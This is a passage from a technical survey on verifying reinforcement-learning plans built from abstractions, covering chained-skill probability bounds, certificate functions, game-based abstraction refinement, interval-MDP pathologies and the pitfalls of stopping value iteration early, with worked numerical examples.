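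The theorem is also limited because the estimate approaches an average over the concrete states the agent happened to visit, the kind of average that misled the planner in the two-route example. To guarantee the performance of a learned plan, Starre and colleagues must therefore assume that the states in each group are similar. An agent that sees only the groups cannot check this assumption.

A simulator removes part of the difficulty. Starre and colleagues note that it can supply independent samples, so the usual inequalities apply again. If a designer can also start the simulator in chosen concrete states, they can compare the members of a group directly before the agent acts.

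## Proofs about abstract actions and chained skills

Bisimulations and homomorphisms compare the abstract and concrete models one step at a time. A skill may take hundreds of steps, but the abstract model represents them as a single transition. A proof about skills therefore has to cover where each skill may start, where it stops, and how likely it is to stop there.

### What a skill has to guarantee

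*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for planning with separately trained skills. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended it to agents that observe only part of the state, for example through a camera. In both versions, each skill has an entry set of states where it may start, an exit set where it stops, and a time limit. The skill succeeds if the agent reaches the exit set in time.

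If a skill succeeds with probability at least p from every state in its entry set, the planner can treat it as one abstract action with success probability p. If touching a forbidden state also counts as failure, p is a lower bound on the skill's reach-avoid probability.

The agent must also recognise that it has reached the exit set, which is easy if it observes the full state. With only a camera, it may need an external signal to stop the skill, and Neary and colleagues assume one exists. A robot that wrongly concludes it has reached a doorway would start its next skill outside that skill's entry set, where the bound on success does not apply.

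### Chaining skills

Two skills can be chained only if the exit set of the first lies inside the entry set of the second. Neary and colleagues also require that, for any two skills in the collection, the exit set of one lies either entirely inside the entry set of the other or entirely outside it. The same skills are then available wherever in the exit set the agent stops, so the planner can treat the exit set as part of a single abstract state. In the abstract model, a skill with bound p leads to the abstract state containing its exit set with probability p and to a failure state with probability 1 − p.

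Suppose a plan runs n skills in a row, with lower bounds p₁ to pₙ on their success probabilities. The first skill succeeds with probability at least p₁, and success leaves the agent somewhere in the entry set of the second. The second skill succeeds with probability at least p₂ from every state in that set, so its average success probability over the states where the first might stop is also at least p₂. Both skills therefore succeed with probability at least p₁ × p₂, and repeating the argument gives the product of all n bounds. Failures do not have to be independent, because p₂ holds for every state in which the first skill might succeed and stop. Neary and colleagues prove the general theorem, which covers any policy on the abstract model, including one that chooses skills at random.

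The product falls quickly as the chain gets longer:

| Number of skills | Guaranteed total if each skill has 0.95 | Needed from each skill for a total of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.995 |

Five skills run in sequence, each guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 0.95, give a total guarantee of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774. For a total of 0.9, each skill needs 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 0.979, so each may fail in about 2% of runs. If one skill can reach only 0.92, the other four need about 0.9945 each, which is roughly a quarter of the failure rate they were allowed before. If one skill cannot reach 0.9, improving the others cannot raise the total to 0.9.

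The designer also has to choose the size of the sets where skills meet. A small exit set is hard to reach, which lowers the success rate of the skill that ends there, but a large one means the next skill has to work from more starting states. In a labyrinth where the agent rolls a ball, Neary and colleagues made these sets circles with a radius of half a metre and limited the ball's speed to half a metre per second. Without the speed limit, the ball could enter a circle too fast for the next skill to control.

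The guarantee can be pessimistic because the abstract model treats every missed exit as final. A robot that runs out of time just short of a doorway could often try again, but the product does not include runs that succeed after a retry.

### When the bound is only an average

The proof fails if p is an average over starting states instead of a lower bound for each one. Suppose an engineer tests a skill from 20 starting positions. It always succeeds from 19 of them and always fails from the other, so its average success rate is 0.95. If the previous skill always ends in the position where this skill fails, the chain never succeeds.

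A guarantee can also fail in less extreme cases. Suppose each of five skills succeeds with probability 1 from half of its starting states and 0.9 from the other half. Each skill's average is 0.95, and the product of the five averages is 0.774. But if the agent always starts each skill in the worse half, the true probability is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The merged state m in the two-route example led to the same mistake, because the planner averaged over u and v although the fast route leads only to v.

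An average over starting states is safe if it weights each state by how often the agent arrives there after the earlier skills succeed. But those frequencies can change when an engineer retrains an earlier skill or a new plan brings the agent into a room through a different door. A bound that holds from every starting state remains valid after such changes.

### Giving each subtask a minimum probability

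Suppose the whole task has a threshold of 0.95. Neary and colleagues choose the bounds for the individual skills by solving an optimization problem that minimizes the sum of the bounds while ensuring that some abstract policy still meets the threshold. A skill that the policy does not use gets a bound of 0 and needs no training.

After each round of training, the method estimates how often the skill succeeds, then solves the problem again. Once a skill has used up its training budget, the planner can't require a success rate higher than the estimate, so it may have to find another route.

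Neary and colleagues first tested this on a grid labyrinth with 1,600 states, in which some rooms contain lava. Each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by another. The shortest route used four skills and passed through the lava rooms. Partway through training, the method required a success rate of about 0.97 from two of these skills and 1.0 from the other two. The skill for the first lava room reached only 0.88 after 500,000 training steps, so the planner switched to a longer route around the lava. This route required about 0.99 from each of its five skills, for a product of 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

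Training the skills took fewer than two million steps in total, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth, trained with the same learning algorithm, took about 30 million. In the version with the rolling ball, the skills took 450,000 steps, and the single policy still fell short of the threshold after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the designer gave the chained system its entry and exit sets. The speed-up therefore shows the benefit of a good decomposition but doesn't account for the difficulty of finding one.

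Another experiment used four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. By the fourth, the planner could reuse skills from the earlier ones. Before the agent had taken a step in that labyrinth, the planner correctly predicted that the new chain of skills would meet the 0.95 threshold. This is a fully a priori check, although it relies on the rooms behaving as they did before.

The evidence for the individual skills is weaker than the theorem requires. Neary and colleagues ran each skill 300 times from starting states drawn uniformly at random, which estimates its average success rate instead of its success rate from the worst starting state. They describe the results as rough estimates of the lower bound, especially for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many starting states. The estimates also have sampling error, since a skill with a true success rate of 0.99 has about a 5% chance of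 succeeding in all 300 runs. The predictions closely matched the success rates measured in simulation, but they do not prove that the threshold holds.

### Certified policies on a task graph

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, replace the test runs with a mathematical certificate for each skill. Their method, CLAPS, works on continuous systems whose dynamics and noise distribution are known. It trains a neural network policy together with a function C, which assigns a number to every state and satisfies four conditions:

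- C is never negative.
- C is at most 1 in the starting region.
- C is at least λ in the forbidden region, where λ is greater than 1.
- Outside the target, wherever C is at most λ, its expected value after one step is lower by at least a fixed amount.

To enter the forbidden region, the agent must move from a state where C is at most 1 to one where it is at least λ. Since C falls on average, the probability of this is at most 1/λ. Because C is never negative, it cannot keep falling forever, so the agent cannot stay below λ indefinitely without reaching the target. The agent therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, with no time limit. This bound holds from every state in the starting region, as the chaining argument requires.

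Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that uses the minimum number of steps the agent needs to reach the forbidden region. With typical values from their experiment, the guarantee rises from 0.9 to about 0.918 for λ = 10, and from 0.99 to about 0.9987 for λ = 100. These small gains matter in a long chain of skills because the bounds multiply.

CLAPS represents the task as a graph without cycles. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is a reach-avoid task that leads from one region to another. CLAPS starts with a probability bound of 1 at the initial region and works forwards. For each new region, it multiplies the bound of each preceding region by the certified probability of the connecting edge, and keeps the largest product. If a region's bound is below the overall threshold, CLAPS does not train any skills that start there, because multiplying by more probabilities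 cannot raise the bound.

The test environment is a three-by-three grid of rooms, with walls that the agent must not touch and random noise in its movements. Žikelić and colleagues first tried to certify a single policy from the first room to the last, but the policy sometimes hit a wall, and the method found no guarantee for it. They then split the task into edges between rooms, with a limit of four hours per edge, and certified nine edges with lower bounds between 0.577 and 0.751.

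The best bound for the whole task was 0.33, which matches the product of three certified edges, 0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 ≈ 0.331. This improves on having no guarantee, but it is far too low for most safety requirements. A three-skill chain needs about 0.965 from each skill to guarantee 0.9, and the best edge had only 0.751.

The true success rate may be much higher than 0.33. In the simulated runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the three chained policies, the agent never hit a wall. They note that the method does not guarantee tight bounds and may fail to return a policy. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026), most related methods give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, so a suitable certificate function may not exist even when the system meets its threshold.

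A failed search for a certificate is not evidence that the policy is unsafe. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) gives an example for a different type of certificate, which requires a positive probability of staying in the safe set forever. If the safe set is bounded and the noise is Gaussian, every run may eventually leave it. The certificate then cannot establish any positive probability of success, although many runs may reach the target before leaving the safe set.

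### Realizable abstractions

Cipollone and colleagues start from a given abstract model and ask whether there are skills that behave as it predicts. Each skill runs until the agent leaves its current group of states. For each abstract action, the model predicts U, the discounted reward the agent collects inside the group, and H(y), the discounted probability that the next group the agent enters is y. An exit after t steps is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, so H(y) depends on both how likely the exit is and how long it takes.

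Let u(s) and h(y | s) be the corresponding quantities for a skill that starts in concrete state s. The skill realizes the abstract action with tolerances α and β if, for every state s where the agent can enter the group from the previous one,

(1 − γ) · [U − u(s)] ≤ α, and

(1 − γ) · [H(y) − h(y | s)] ≤ β for every other group y.

An abstraction is realizable if every abstract action has such a skill. The inequalities limit only how far the skill may fall short of the prediction, so the skill may perform better than predicted.

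Realizability alone does not make an abstraction useful. Even an abstract model that predicts no reward and no chance of leaving any group is realizable, because every skill does at least that well. Cipollone and colleagues add a second condition, admissibility. An abstraction is admissible if, for every skill the agent could run in a group, some abstract action has values of U and H at least as high from every entry state. Admissibility makes the abstract model optimistic, and realizability keeps it from predicting much more than skills can achieve. Together, they ensure that the best abstract plan leads to a nearly optimal concrete policy.

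Every homomorphism satisfies both conditions with α = β = 0. It is realizable because each concrete state in a group has an action that reproduces the abstract transition exactly, so a skill can take the matching action at every step until the agent leaves the group. The result is the same from every starting state.

A realizable abstraction need not be a homomorphism, because it has to match only the overall result from the entry states. For example, suppose a corridor is three cells long and the agent always enters at the end opposite the door. Only the last cell has a door, so the cells have different one-step probabilities of leaving, and a homomorphism cannot merge them. But a skill that walks the length of the corridor always takes three steps, so a single abstract action can represent it exactly.

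The bound on the lifted policy's loss of value is

α / (1 − γ)² + βn / [(1 − γ)² (1 − γ̄)],

where n is the number of abstract states and γ̄ is the discount factor of the abstract model. The number of concrete states does not appear, so the bound applies even to continuous systems. But the tolerances may have to be very small. With γ = 0.99, γ̄ = 0.9, ten abstract states and α = 0, keeping the loss below 1% of the largest possible value requires a β of at most one millionth. This corresponds to an error of 0.0001 in H.

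The bound also concerns discounted value, which does not determine whether a plan meets a probability threshold. Cipollone and colleagues give an example of a deterministic grid in which the exit from a group is 11 steps from one entry state and 21 from another. The agent can reach the exit with certainty from both, but with γ = 0.95 the discounted probabilities are about 0.57 and 0.34. An abstract value of 0.6 is therefore nearly right for the first entry and much too high for the second. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces this distortion, but the bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

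### Learning the skills with RARL

Cipollone and colleagues also propose an algorithm, RARL, that learns the skills in a simulator. It plans on the abstract model and follows the plan until the agent enters a group for which it has no suitable skill. There it trains a new skill to maximise reward, under the constraint that the discounted probability of moving to each next group is at most a small tolerance below the abstract model's prediction. Any constrained learning algorithm with a suitable guarantee can do this training.

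RARL can correct an abstract model that greatly overestimates rewards. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 for crossing a room, but the best skill earns only 2. RARL learns the skill, lowers the abstract reward to about 2 and plans again. Overestimates encourage the agent to try actions it has not yet learned. Underestimating an action's reward could be more harmful, because the planner might never choose the action and the error would then go undetected.

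The main theorem is that, with high probability, RARL's policy is nearly optimal in all but a limited number of episodes. This number is polynomial in the size of the abstract model and the number of samples needed to learn one skill. With ten groups and four abstract actions, for example, there are at most 10² × 4 = 400 skills to learn, because each skill also depends on the previous group. The theorem does not identify the episodes in which the policy is worse, which is a reason to finish learning in a simulator.

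RARL does not tolerate errors in the abstract transition probabilities, which must already be realizable, or in the grouping of states, which stays fixed. These parts of the model caused the false guarantee in the two-route example. RARL also trains each skill for the mix of entry states that the agent currently encounters, not for each entry state separately. The theorem avoids the problem with averages by assuming that old skills remain good enough when new ones change this mix. Cipollone and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how often these conditions hold in practice.

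### Preserving expected value

In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024) start with a fixed set of skills and learn an abstract state for planning with them. The abstract state must contain all the information about the concrete state that helps predict which skills can start and where each one will stop. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for simulated sequences of skills to have the same probabilities in the abstract and concrete models. If every skill ends with the same distribution of states wherever it starts, a finite set of abstract states is enough.

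Under this condition, the value of a policy in an abstract state equals the average of its values over the concrete states that the agent might be in. This average can hide a high risk from one of those states. Suppose a warehouse robot can start a skill from two positions that share an abstract state, and the skill ends in the same doorway from both. The robot never enters the loading bay on the way from the first position, but it does in 20% of runs from the second. If both positions are equally likely and the reward includes a penalty for entering the bay, the abstract model gives an average risk of 10%. A designer who needs at least an 85% chance of staying out would accept the skill, although the chance from the second position is only 80%.

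One remedy is to make the skill stop as soon as the robot enters the loading bay. The two positions then lead to different stopping states, so the condition no longer allows the planner to merge them.

Even an exact expected value does not determine the probability of success when the reward also includes costs. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs 0.2 has an expected value of 0.75, as does a plan that succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs 0.05. Only the first meets a success threshold of 0.9. The planner would have to track the probability of success separately, without discounting or costs.

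In practice, the abstract state comes from a neural network that satisfies the condition only approximately. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris train it to keep as much predictive information as possible, which reduces the average prediction error over the states in the training data. They report that the resulting models made learning more efficient in simulated mazes and a pinball game. But a state that is rare in the data can have a large error that barely affects the average, and the agent may start in such a state.

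## Computed bounds for finite models

Partition refinement separates two states whenever their probabilities differ at all, so on many models it merges too few states to be useful. A designer can instead keep a coarse abstraction that groups states with different behavior, and compute lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability of success. Some policy meets the requirement if the lower bound is at or above the threshold, and no policy does if the upper bound is below it. Otherwise, the abstraction is too coarse to give an answer.

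### One chooser or two players

The simplest way to represent the hidden concrete state is to treat it as one more choice. This gives an ordinary MDP, called a quotient, in which a single chooser picks both the concrete state and the action. The chooser can do anything a real policy can, so its best probability of success is at least as high as the best real policy's.

In the two-route example, with u and v merged into m, the chooser takes the fast route and then decides that m is u, which gives 0.9. No real policy can do this, because the fast route always leads to v. The quotient therefore gives only an upper bound on the maximum. A chooser that minimises takes the slow route and decides that m is v, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is a lower bound on what the worst policy achieves, but it is of little use for bounding the best one.

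Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, give the two choices to separate players. (They published a first version in 2006.) When the system enters a group, one player, which we can call the selector, picks a concrete state in it. The agent then picks an action available in that state, and chance determines the next group. If the selector works against the agent, the game gives a lower bound L on the best policy's chance of success. If it helps the agent, the game gives an upper bound U. For a group x with k steps left, outside the goal and forbidden sets,

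L(x, k) = min over s in x of max over a of Σ P(y | s, a) · L(y, k − 1),

U(x, k) = max over s in x of max over a of Σ P(y | s, a) · U(y, k − 1),

where the sums run over groups y. The same game also bounds the worst policy, if the agent minimises instead. For the two routes, the four combinations are:

| Agent | Selector | Result | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises | minimises | 0.60 | best policy, from below |
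| maximises | maximises | 0.90 | best policy, from above |
| minimises | minimises | 0.48 | worst policy, from below |
| minimises | maximises | 0.72 | worst policy, from above |

The true success probability is 0.72 under the best policy and 0.6 under the worst, so both values lie within their bounds. A threshold of 0.7 falls between 0.6 and 0.9, so the game neither proves nor refutes it. The same game would prove a threshold of 0.55 and refute one of 0.95.

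The lower bound also applies to the lifted policy, in which the agent takes the action that achieves the maximum in the formula for L in each concrete state s. If its chance of success with k − 1 steps left is at least L in every state, then with k steps left it is at least Σ P(y | s, a) · L(y, k − 1). This is at least L(x, k), because L(x, k) is the minimum over all states in x. The bound follows by induction on k. In the example the agent goes fast, as it did under the averaged model, but the game gives a lower bound of only 0.6, which equals the agent's actual chance of success.

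The lower bound depends on the order of the moves. In the corridor with a dock in the middle, suppose we merge the two positions next to the dock. The selector picks one of them, the agent then chooses "east" or "west" to reach the dock, and the lower bound is 1. If the agent had to move first, the selector could always pick the position from which that move leads away from the dock. Letting the agent move second is justified because the real agent sees its concrete state. The lifted policy may then choose different actions in two states of the same group, unlike the lifted policies in the earlier sections.

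In the game, concrete states in the same group share one entry if they have the same choices of probabilities over next groups, so a state w that behaves exactly like u would not need a new entry.

A two-player game helps most when good and bad policies differ widely. If the best policy almost always succeeds and the worst almost always fails, a quotient gives bounds close to 0 and 1 even when the abstraction is excellent, so nobody can tell from the bounds whether to refine it. In a seven-state example by Kattenbelt and colleagues, the minimum probability of reaching a target is 0.15. The game bounds it between 0 and 0.5, while a quotient with the same groups gives only 0 to 1.

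### Splitting where the bounds disagree

When the bounds are too far apart, the game also indicates which groups to split. Kattenbelt and colleagues use this in an automatic loop:

1. Start with three groups, containing the initial states, the target states and everything else. (A reach-avoid problem also needs a group for the forbidden states.)
2. Build the game and compute both bounds.
3. Stop if the bounds are close enough.
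4. Otherwise, compare the states the selector picks for the lower bound with those it picks for the upper bound. Split each group in which they differ, and return to step 2.

For the two routes, the selector picks v for the lower bound and u for the upper bound. After the loop splits m, both bounds equal 0.72, which proves that the threshold of 0.7 is met. A designer who cares only about a threshold can stop earlier, as soon as the threshold lies outside the interval between the bounds.

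Step 4 has two versions. Strategy-based refinement uses one optimal strategy for each bound and splits a group into at most three parts: the states corresponding to the lower bound's choice, those corresponding to the upper bound's choice, and the rest. Value-based refinement uses all optimal choices and can split a group into up to four parts, because states that are optimal for both bounds can form their own part. Both versions always make the partition strictly finer, so the loop terminates on a finite model. Neither separates bisimilar states that start in the same group.

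Kattenbelt and colleagues tested the loop on models of network protocols and a randomised algorithm. They stopped when the relative gap between the bounds at the initial state fell below 0.0001. These are their results for value-based refinement on the largest instance of each model, with the time PRISM needed to solve the full model for comparison:

| Model | Concrete states | Abstract states | Splitting rounds | Time (s) | PRISM (s) |
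|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf address assignment | 2,092,513 | 855 | 128 | 3,300 | 270 |
| Wireless LAN | 1,295,218 | 3,605 | 406 | 4,625 | 90 |
| CSMA/CD network access | 2,221,189 | 3,176 | 267 | 3,580 | 134 |
| FireWire leader election | 84,152 | 5,572 | 2,379 | 7,681 | 25 |
| Randomised consensus | 1,257,216 | 4,144 | 1,027 | 34,133 | 14,956 |

The first three rows concern probabilities and the last two expected times. On FireWire, strategy-based refinement was much faster, taking 833 seconds and 203 rounds, but it produced 7,956 states.

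The abstractions are small, yet solving the full model was faster in every row, mainly because the prototype built the whole concrete model before deriving each game from it. For Zeroconf, this construction took 3,287 of the 3,300 seconds, and solving the games took about 7. To save time or memory overall, a tool has to build the game directly from the program or model description. Kattenbelt and colleagues report that later work did this for network utilities written in C and for real-time systems with infinitely many states.

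### What to store and when to split

Other refinement methods differ in how much of the concrete model they keep in memory and in what triggers a split.

| Method | What it stores | When it splits |
|---|---|---|
| Game refinement | A game with the distinct behaviours in each group | After solving, where the two bounds rely on different states |
| Magnifying-lens abstraction | Two bounds per group, plus values for the states of one group at a time | After solving, where a group's bounds are too far apart |
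| Counterexample-guided refinement | An abstract MDP and a set of suspicious paths | When the concrete model cannot produce those paths |
| Lazy abstraction | Explored states, each with a description of the states it represents | During exploration, when an action is available in only some of those states |

*Magnifying-Lens Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* (de Alfaro and Roy, 2006) presents a method designed for a case where the game does badly. A robot crosses a minefield to the opposite corner, and each move can set off a mine if one is close. The positions in a large area without mines are natural candidates for merging, because they all have almost the same chance of success. However, only positions on the edge of the area have moves that leave it. A hostile selector can keep the robot inside by picking an interior position at every step, so the lower bound is 0. Refinement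 splits off the edge positions one layer at a time until hardly any merged states remain.

Magnifying-lens abstraction avoids this by using the real transitions inside each group. It computes values for all the concrete states of one group at a time, using the stored bounds of other groups for transitions that leave it. It then keeps only the lowest and highest values as that group's bounds. Once the bounds settle, it splits every group whose bounds differ by more than the required accuracy.

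On a minefield of 512 by 512 positions with 100 mines, de Alfaro and Roy started with 576 groups. The method needed 4,326 groups to bring every gap below 0.001, and it stored at most 9,136 values at once, compared with 262,144 for the full model. For an accuracy of 0.1, it stored at most 4,276 values. Their table of results implies 7 to 11 times fewer updates than solving the full model, but their text gives a factor of 5 to 7.

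The saving in memory is limited. With N states in R equal groups, the method stores 2R bounds and N/R values for the magnified group. This total is smallest when R = √(N/2), where it equals √(8N), or 1,448 values for this minefield. Because the minimum grows with N, the method cannot handle infinite models. It also still has to visit every concrete state and doesn't give the agent a small model to plan on.

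Which method is more compact depends on the problem. For a Zeroconf model with 26,121 states and an accuracy of 0.001, Kattenbelt and colleagues cite 131 groups for magnifying-lens abstraction, the largest containing 1,005 states, compared with 699 abstract states for their game abstraction. The game abstraction did not grow when they increased the number of network addresses from 32 to 128.

Counterexample-guided refinement starts from a claim such as "no policy reaches the goal with probability above 0.8". In the two-route example, the quotient's upper bound of 0.9 is too high to prove this. The method looks for a set of abstract paths whose total probability exceeds 0.8, and finds the path in which the agent goes fast and m behaves like u. It checks this path against the concrete model, where fast leads to v, so the path is spurious and the method splits u from v. PASS, a tool by Hermanns,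 Wachter and Zhang, works this way on models written in PRISM's language and derives new splitting conditions from the spurious paths.

Kattenbelt and colleagues note that the set of paths can be very large or even infinite, in which case the method may not terminate. Using a game avoids listing paths and also makes it possible to compute values without setting a threshold, such as the highest probability of failure. Kattenbelt and colleagues report that a later version of PASS used their games, ran faster and produced smaller abstractions.

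These methods all alternate between solving an abstract model and splitting it. *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik, 2024) instead splits during exploration. Each node in its graph has a concrete state and an abstract label, which initially covers all states. If the concrete state and any state the label covers differ in which actions are available, the algorithm narrows the label. When it reaches a state that an existing node's label covers, it adds a link to that node and doesn't explore further from the new state.

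The finished graph has exactly the same maximum and minimum probabilities of reaching the target as the full model, so the result is closer to bisimulation than to a game abstraction with a gap between its lower and upper bounds. The main advantage comes from stopping before the graph is finished. Szekeres and colleagues combine the algorithm with a method that simulates runs and updates an upper and a lower bound along the way. If the bounds at the initial state get close enough early, the algorithm can stop without exploring the remaining states, and the labels stay broad.

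They tested their algorithms on 104 combinations of models and properties, with a one-hour limit for each. Lazy abstraction reduced a CSMA model from 67,741 states to 24,837, but some planning problems did not shrink at all. The extra work during exploration usually took more time than the smaller model saved, and the version with more flexible labels often ran out of time. Stopping early helped most on the pnueli-zuck model, where it reduced the graph from 1,888 nodes to 239.

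### Finding groups through causes

Refinement loops find the groups step by step. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) instead derives them from the requirement. The method looks for minimal combinations of conditions that guarantee that the probability of success lies in a certain range, and it groups states that satisfy the same combinations. In the running example, an electric taxi must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. One such combination is that the battery holds at least one unit and the taxi is in the corner with the charging station.

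This is finer than dropping whole variables. Battery level might matter far from the charger but hardly matter next to it, so a designer couldn't delete the variable entirely. In 38% of the benchmarks, deleting irrelevant variables left the model unchanged because every variable mattered somewhere. Schmidt and colleagues excluded these benchmarks from the rest of the comparison. Their simplest causal grouping kept less than 20% of the states in 13 of the remaining 14. A more detailed version, which finds causes for one range of values after another, produced larger models but better results, with narrow bounds in 10 of the 14 and good policies in 5.

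Schmidt and colleagues also compared three ways of building an abstract model from the same groups: averaging, an interval MDP and a game. The averaged models often led to nearly optimal policies, but their predictions carry no guarantee, as in the two-route example. The bounds from the interval MDPs and games always enclosed the true value, as the theory requires. The games mostly gave narrower bounds than the interval MDPs, often with no gap.

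Both kinds of bounds are sound for any grouping, so a poor choice of groups can make them useless but not false. This matters when groups are transferred between models. Finding causes requires solving the full model first and sometimes exceeded a 12-hour limit, so causes found in models with about 10,000 states were applied to versions with about a million. The abstractions again had less than 20% of the original states, but some of the resulting policies were as bad as the worst possible one. A designer who used a game would see from its lower bound that such a policy could be bad before running it.

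### Timers with continuous distributions

A finite abstraction can also represent a system whose only continuous quantities are waiting times, such as the time until a component fails or a repair finishes. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) studies stochastic automata, which combine a finite set of locations with random timers. Its abstraction divides each timer's range into intervals, samples an interval with the correct probability, and lets a chooser pick the exact time within it.

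For example, suppose the times until a repair and a second failure are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 5 hours. The system goes down if the failure comes first, which has probability 0.5. With two intervals of 2.5 hours, both times fall into the same interval half the time, and the chooser can then decide which comes first. Ignoring ties at the endpoints, the probability of going down lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Ten intervals narrow this range to between 0.45 and 0.55, but increase the number of combinations from 4 to 100. With five timers, ten intervals would give 100,000 combinations.

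The same chooser picks the exact times and makes the system's own decisions, so the bounds are one-sided, as in a quotient. The computed maximum is an upper bound and the computed minimum a lower bound. These bounds can prove that no maintenance policy leads to failure with probability above 0.01. They cannot prove that some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 when others do not, because the computed minimum covers every policy. D'Argenio and colleagues report that their prototype handles reasonably sized models even with many intervals.

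### When refinement makes a bound worse

Splitting a group can loosen the bounds, even though it adds information. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues found counterexamples in 2013 while trying to prove that splitting never loosens the bounds, and reported them in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*. The problem affects interval MDPs, which store a separate range for each transition probability.

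An example shows this for a reach-avoid probability. A robot is in position a or b, which form one group. Two doors lead to the goal with certainty, and two pits are forbidden. The pits have different labels, so they are in separate groups.

| From | Door c | Door d | Pit e | Pit f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the doors form one group, the robot enters it with probability exactly 0.9 from either position, so the interval MDP gives 0.9 for both bounds. After we split the doors, the probability of entering each door ranges from 0.4 to 0.5, and the probability of entering each pit ranges from 0 to 0.1. These ranges allow 0.4 for each door and 0.1 for each pit, although neither position has these probabilities. They also allow 0.5 for each door and 0 for each pit. The bounds therefore widen to 0.8 and 1, so we can no longer prove the threshold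 of 0.85 that we could prove with the coarse abstraction.

Tagorti and colleagues found a case in which every way of splitting a single group makes the bounds worse. Three states each have an expected total reward of 3.33, and the abstraction that merges them gives exactly this value. Splitting off one state widens the bounds for the other two, to between 2.89 and 3.89.

Tagorti and colleagues prove that interval bounds can't get worse in this way if the concrete MDP is deterministic. Refining an averaged model, however, can increase its average error even in a deterministic MDP. In the game of Kattenbelt and colleagues, refinement never loosens a bound, whether or not the transitions are random. The selector has to pick a whole concrete state, so in the example it must use either the row for a or the row for b, and both give 0.9.

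A designer who uses interval MDPs can still avoid reporting a worse result. The old and new bounds both enclose the true value, so the designer can report the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. The designer must also keep the policy for the better lower bound, which may be the older policy. Even so, the extra refinement has used time and memory without any benefit.

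### Why the computation can stop too early

A sound abstraction guarantees correct bounds only if the software solves the abstract model correctly. For a fixed horizon of k steps, the recursion stops after k rounds. For an unbounded horizon, the usual method is value iteration, which starts with a value of 0 outside the target set and repeats the recursion until the values hardly change. But a small change in one round does not imply that the values are close to their limit.

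Consider a state from which the system crashes with probability 10⁻⁷ in each step, reaches the goal with probability 10⁻⁷ and otherwise stays put. The probability of an eventual crash is 0.5. Value iteration gives 10⁻⁷ after one round, so software that stops when the values change by less than 10⁻⁶ stops there and reports almost no risk. A relative test, which compares the change with the current value, also stops too early. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, it stops after about 912,000 rounds and reports a risk of 0.083, so a requirement that the risk stay below 0.1 would appear to hold.

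Value iteration from 0 always approaches the answer from below. An underestimate is harmless for a lower bound on success but dangerous for an upper bound on failure. The game refinement loop and magnifying-lens abstraction both compute their upper bounds on reachability from below, so stopping early can leave a reported "upper bound" under the true value. De Alfaro and Roy acknowledge that their bounds are correct only up to an error that depends on the stopping tolerance. They note that linear programming would give true bounds but is much slower.

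Two-sided iteration fixes this by computing a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so their difference bounds the remaining error. For the state above, the gap after n rounds is (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, which takes about 69 million rounds to fall below 10⁻⁶. The slow progress is now visible, and software that runs out of time can still report correct, though wide, bounds. Szekeres and colleagues use two-sided methods in all their experiments.

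The upper sequence can get stuck when an agent maximising its chance of reaching the goal has an action that leaves it where it is. The upper value starts at 1 and waiting preserves it, so the maximum stays at 1 forever. The remedy is to find every set of states in which the agent can remain indefinitely, merge each set into a single state and delete the actions that keep the agent inside. This does not change the answer, because an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal. The remedy is more complicated in a game, since whether the system stays in such a set may depend on both players. Rounding errors are a separate problem that requires exact arithmetic or rounding each bound outwards.

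### Separate thresholds for reaching and avoiding

The reach-avoid probability combines both aims in one number. Some requirements instead set a separate threshold for each aim, such as reaching the goal with probability at least 0.65 and crashing with probability at most 0.15. Computing the best value for each separately does not show that a single policy can meet both thresholds, because the two values may come from different policies.

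Suppose that at each step an agent can either "dash" or stop for good. Each dash reaches the goal with probability 0.5, crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. An agent that always dashes reaches the goal with probability 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and crashes with probability 0.17. One that stops immediately does neither. The crash probability is always one fifth of the success probability, so an agent can reach the goal with probability 0.8 or keep its crash risk below 0.1, but not both.

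The success threshold of 0.65 and the crash threshold of 0.15 can be met together, but neither "always dash" nor "always stop" meets both. Dashing at most twice and then stopping does, with a success probability of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 and a crash risk of 0.14. Under this policy, the agent takes different actions in the same state at different times. A policy that ignores time could also meet both thresholds, but only by randomising, for example by dashing with probability 0.9 each time.

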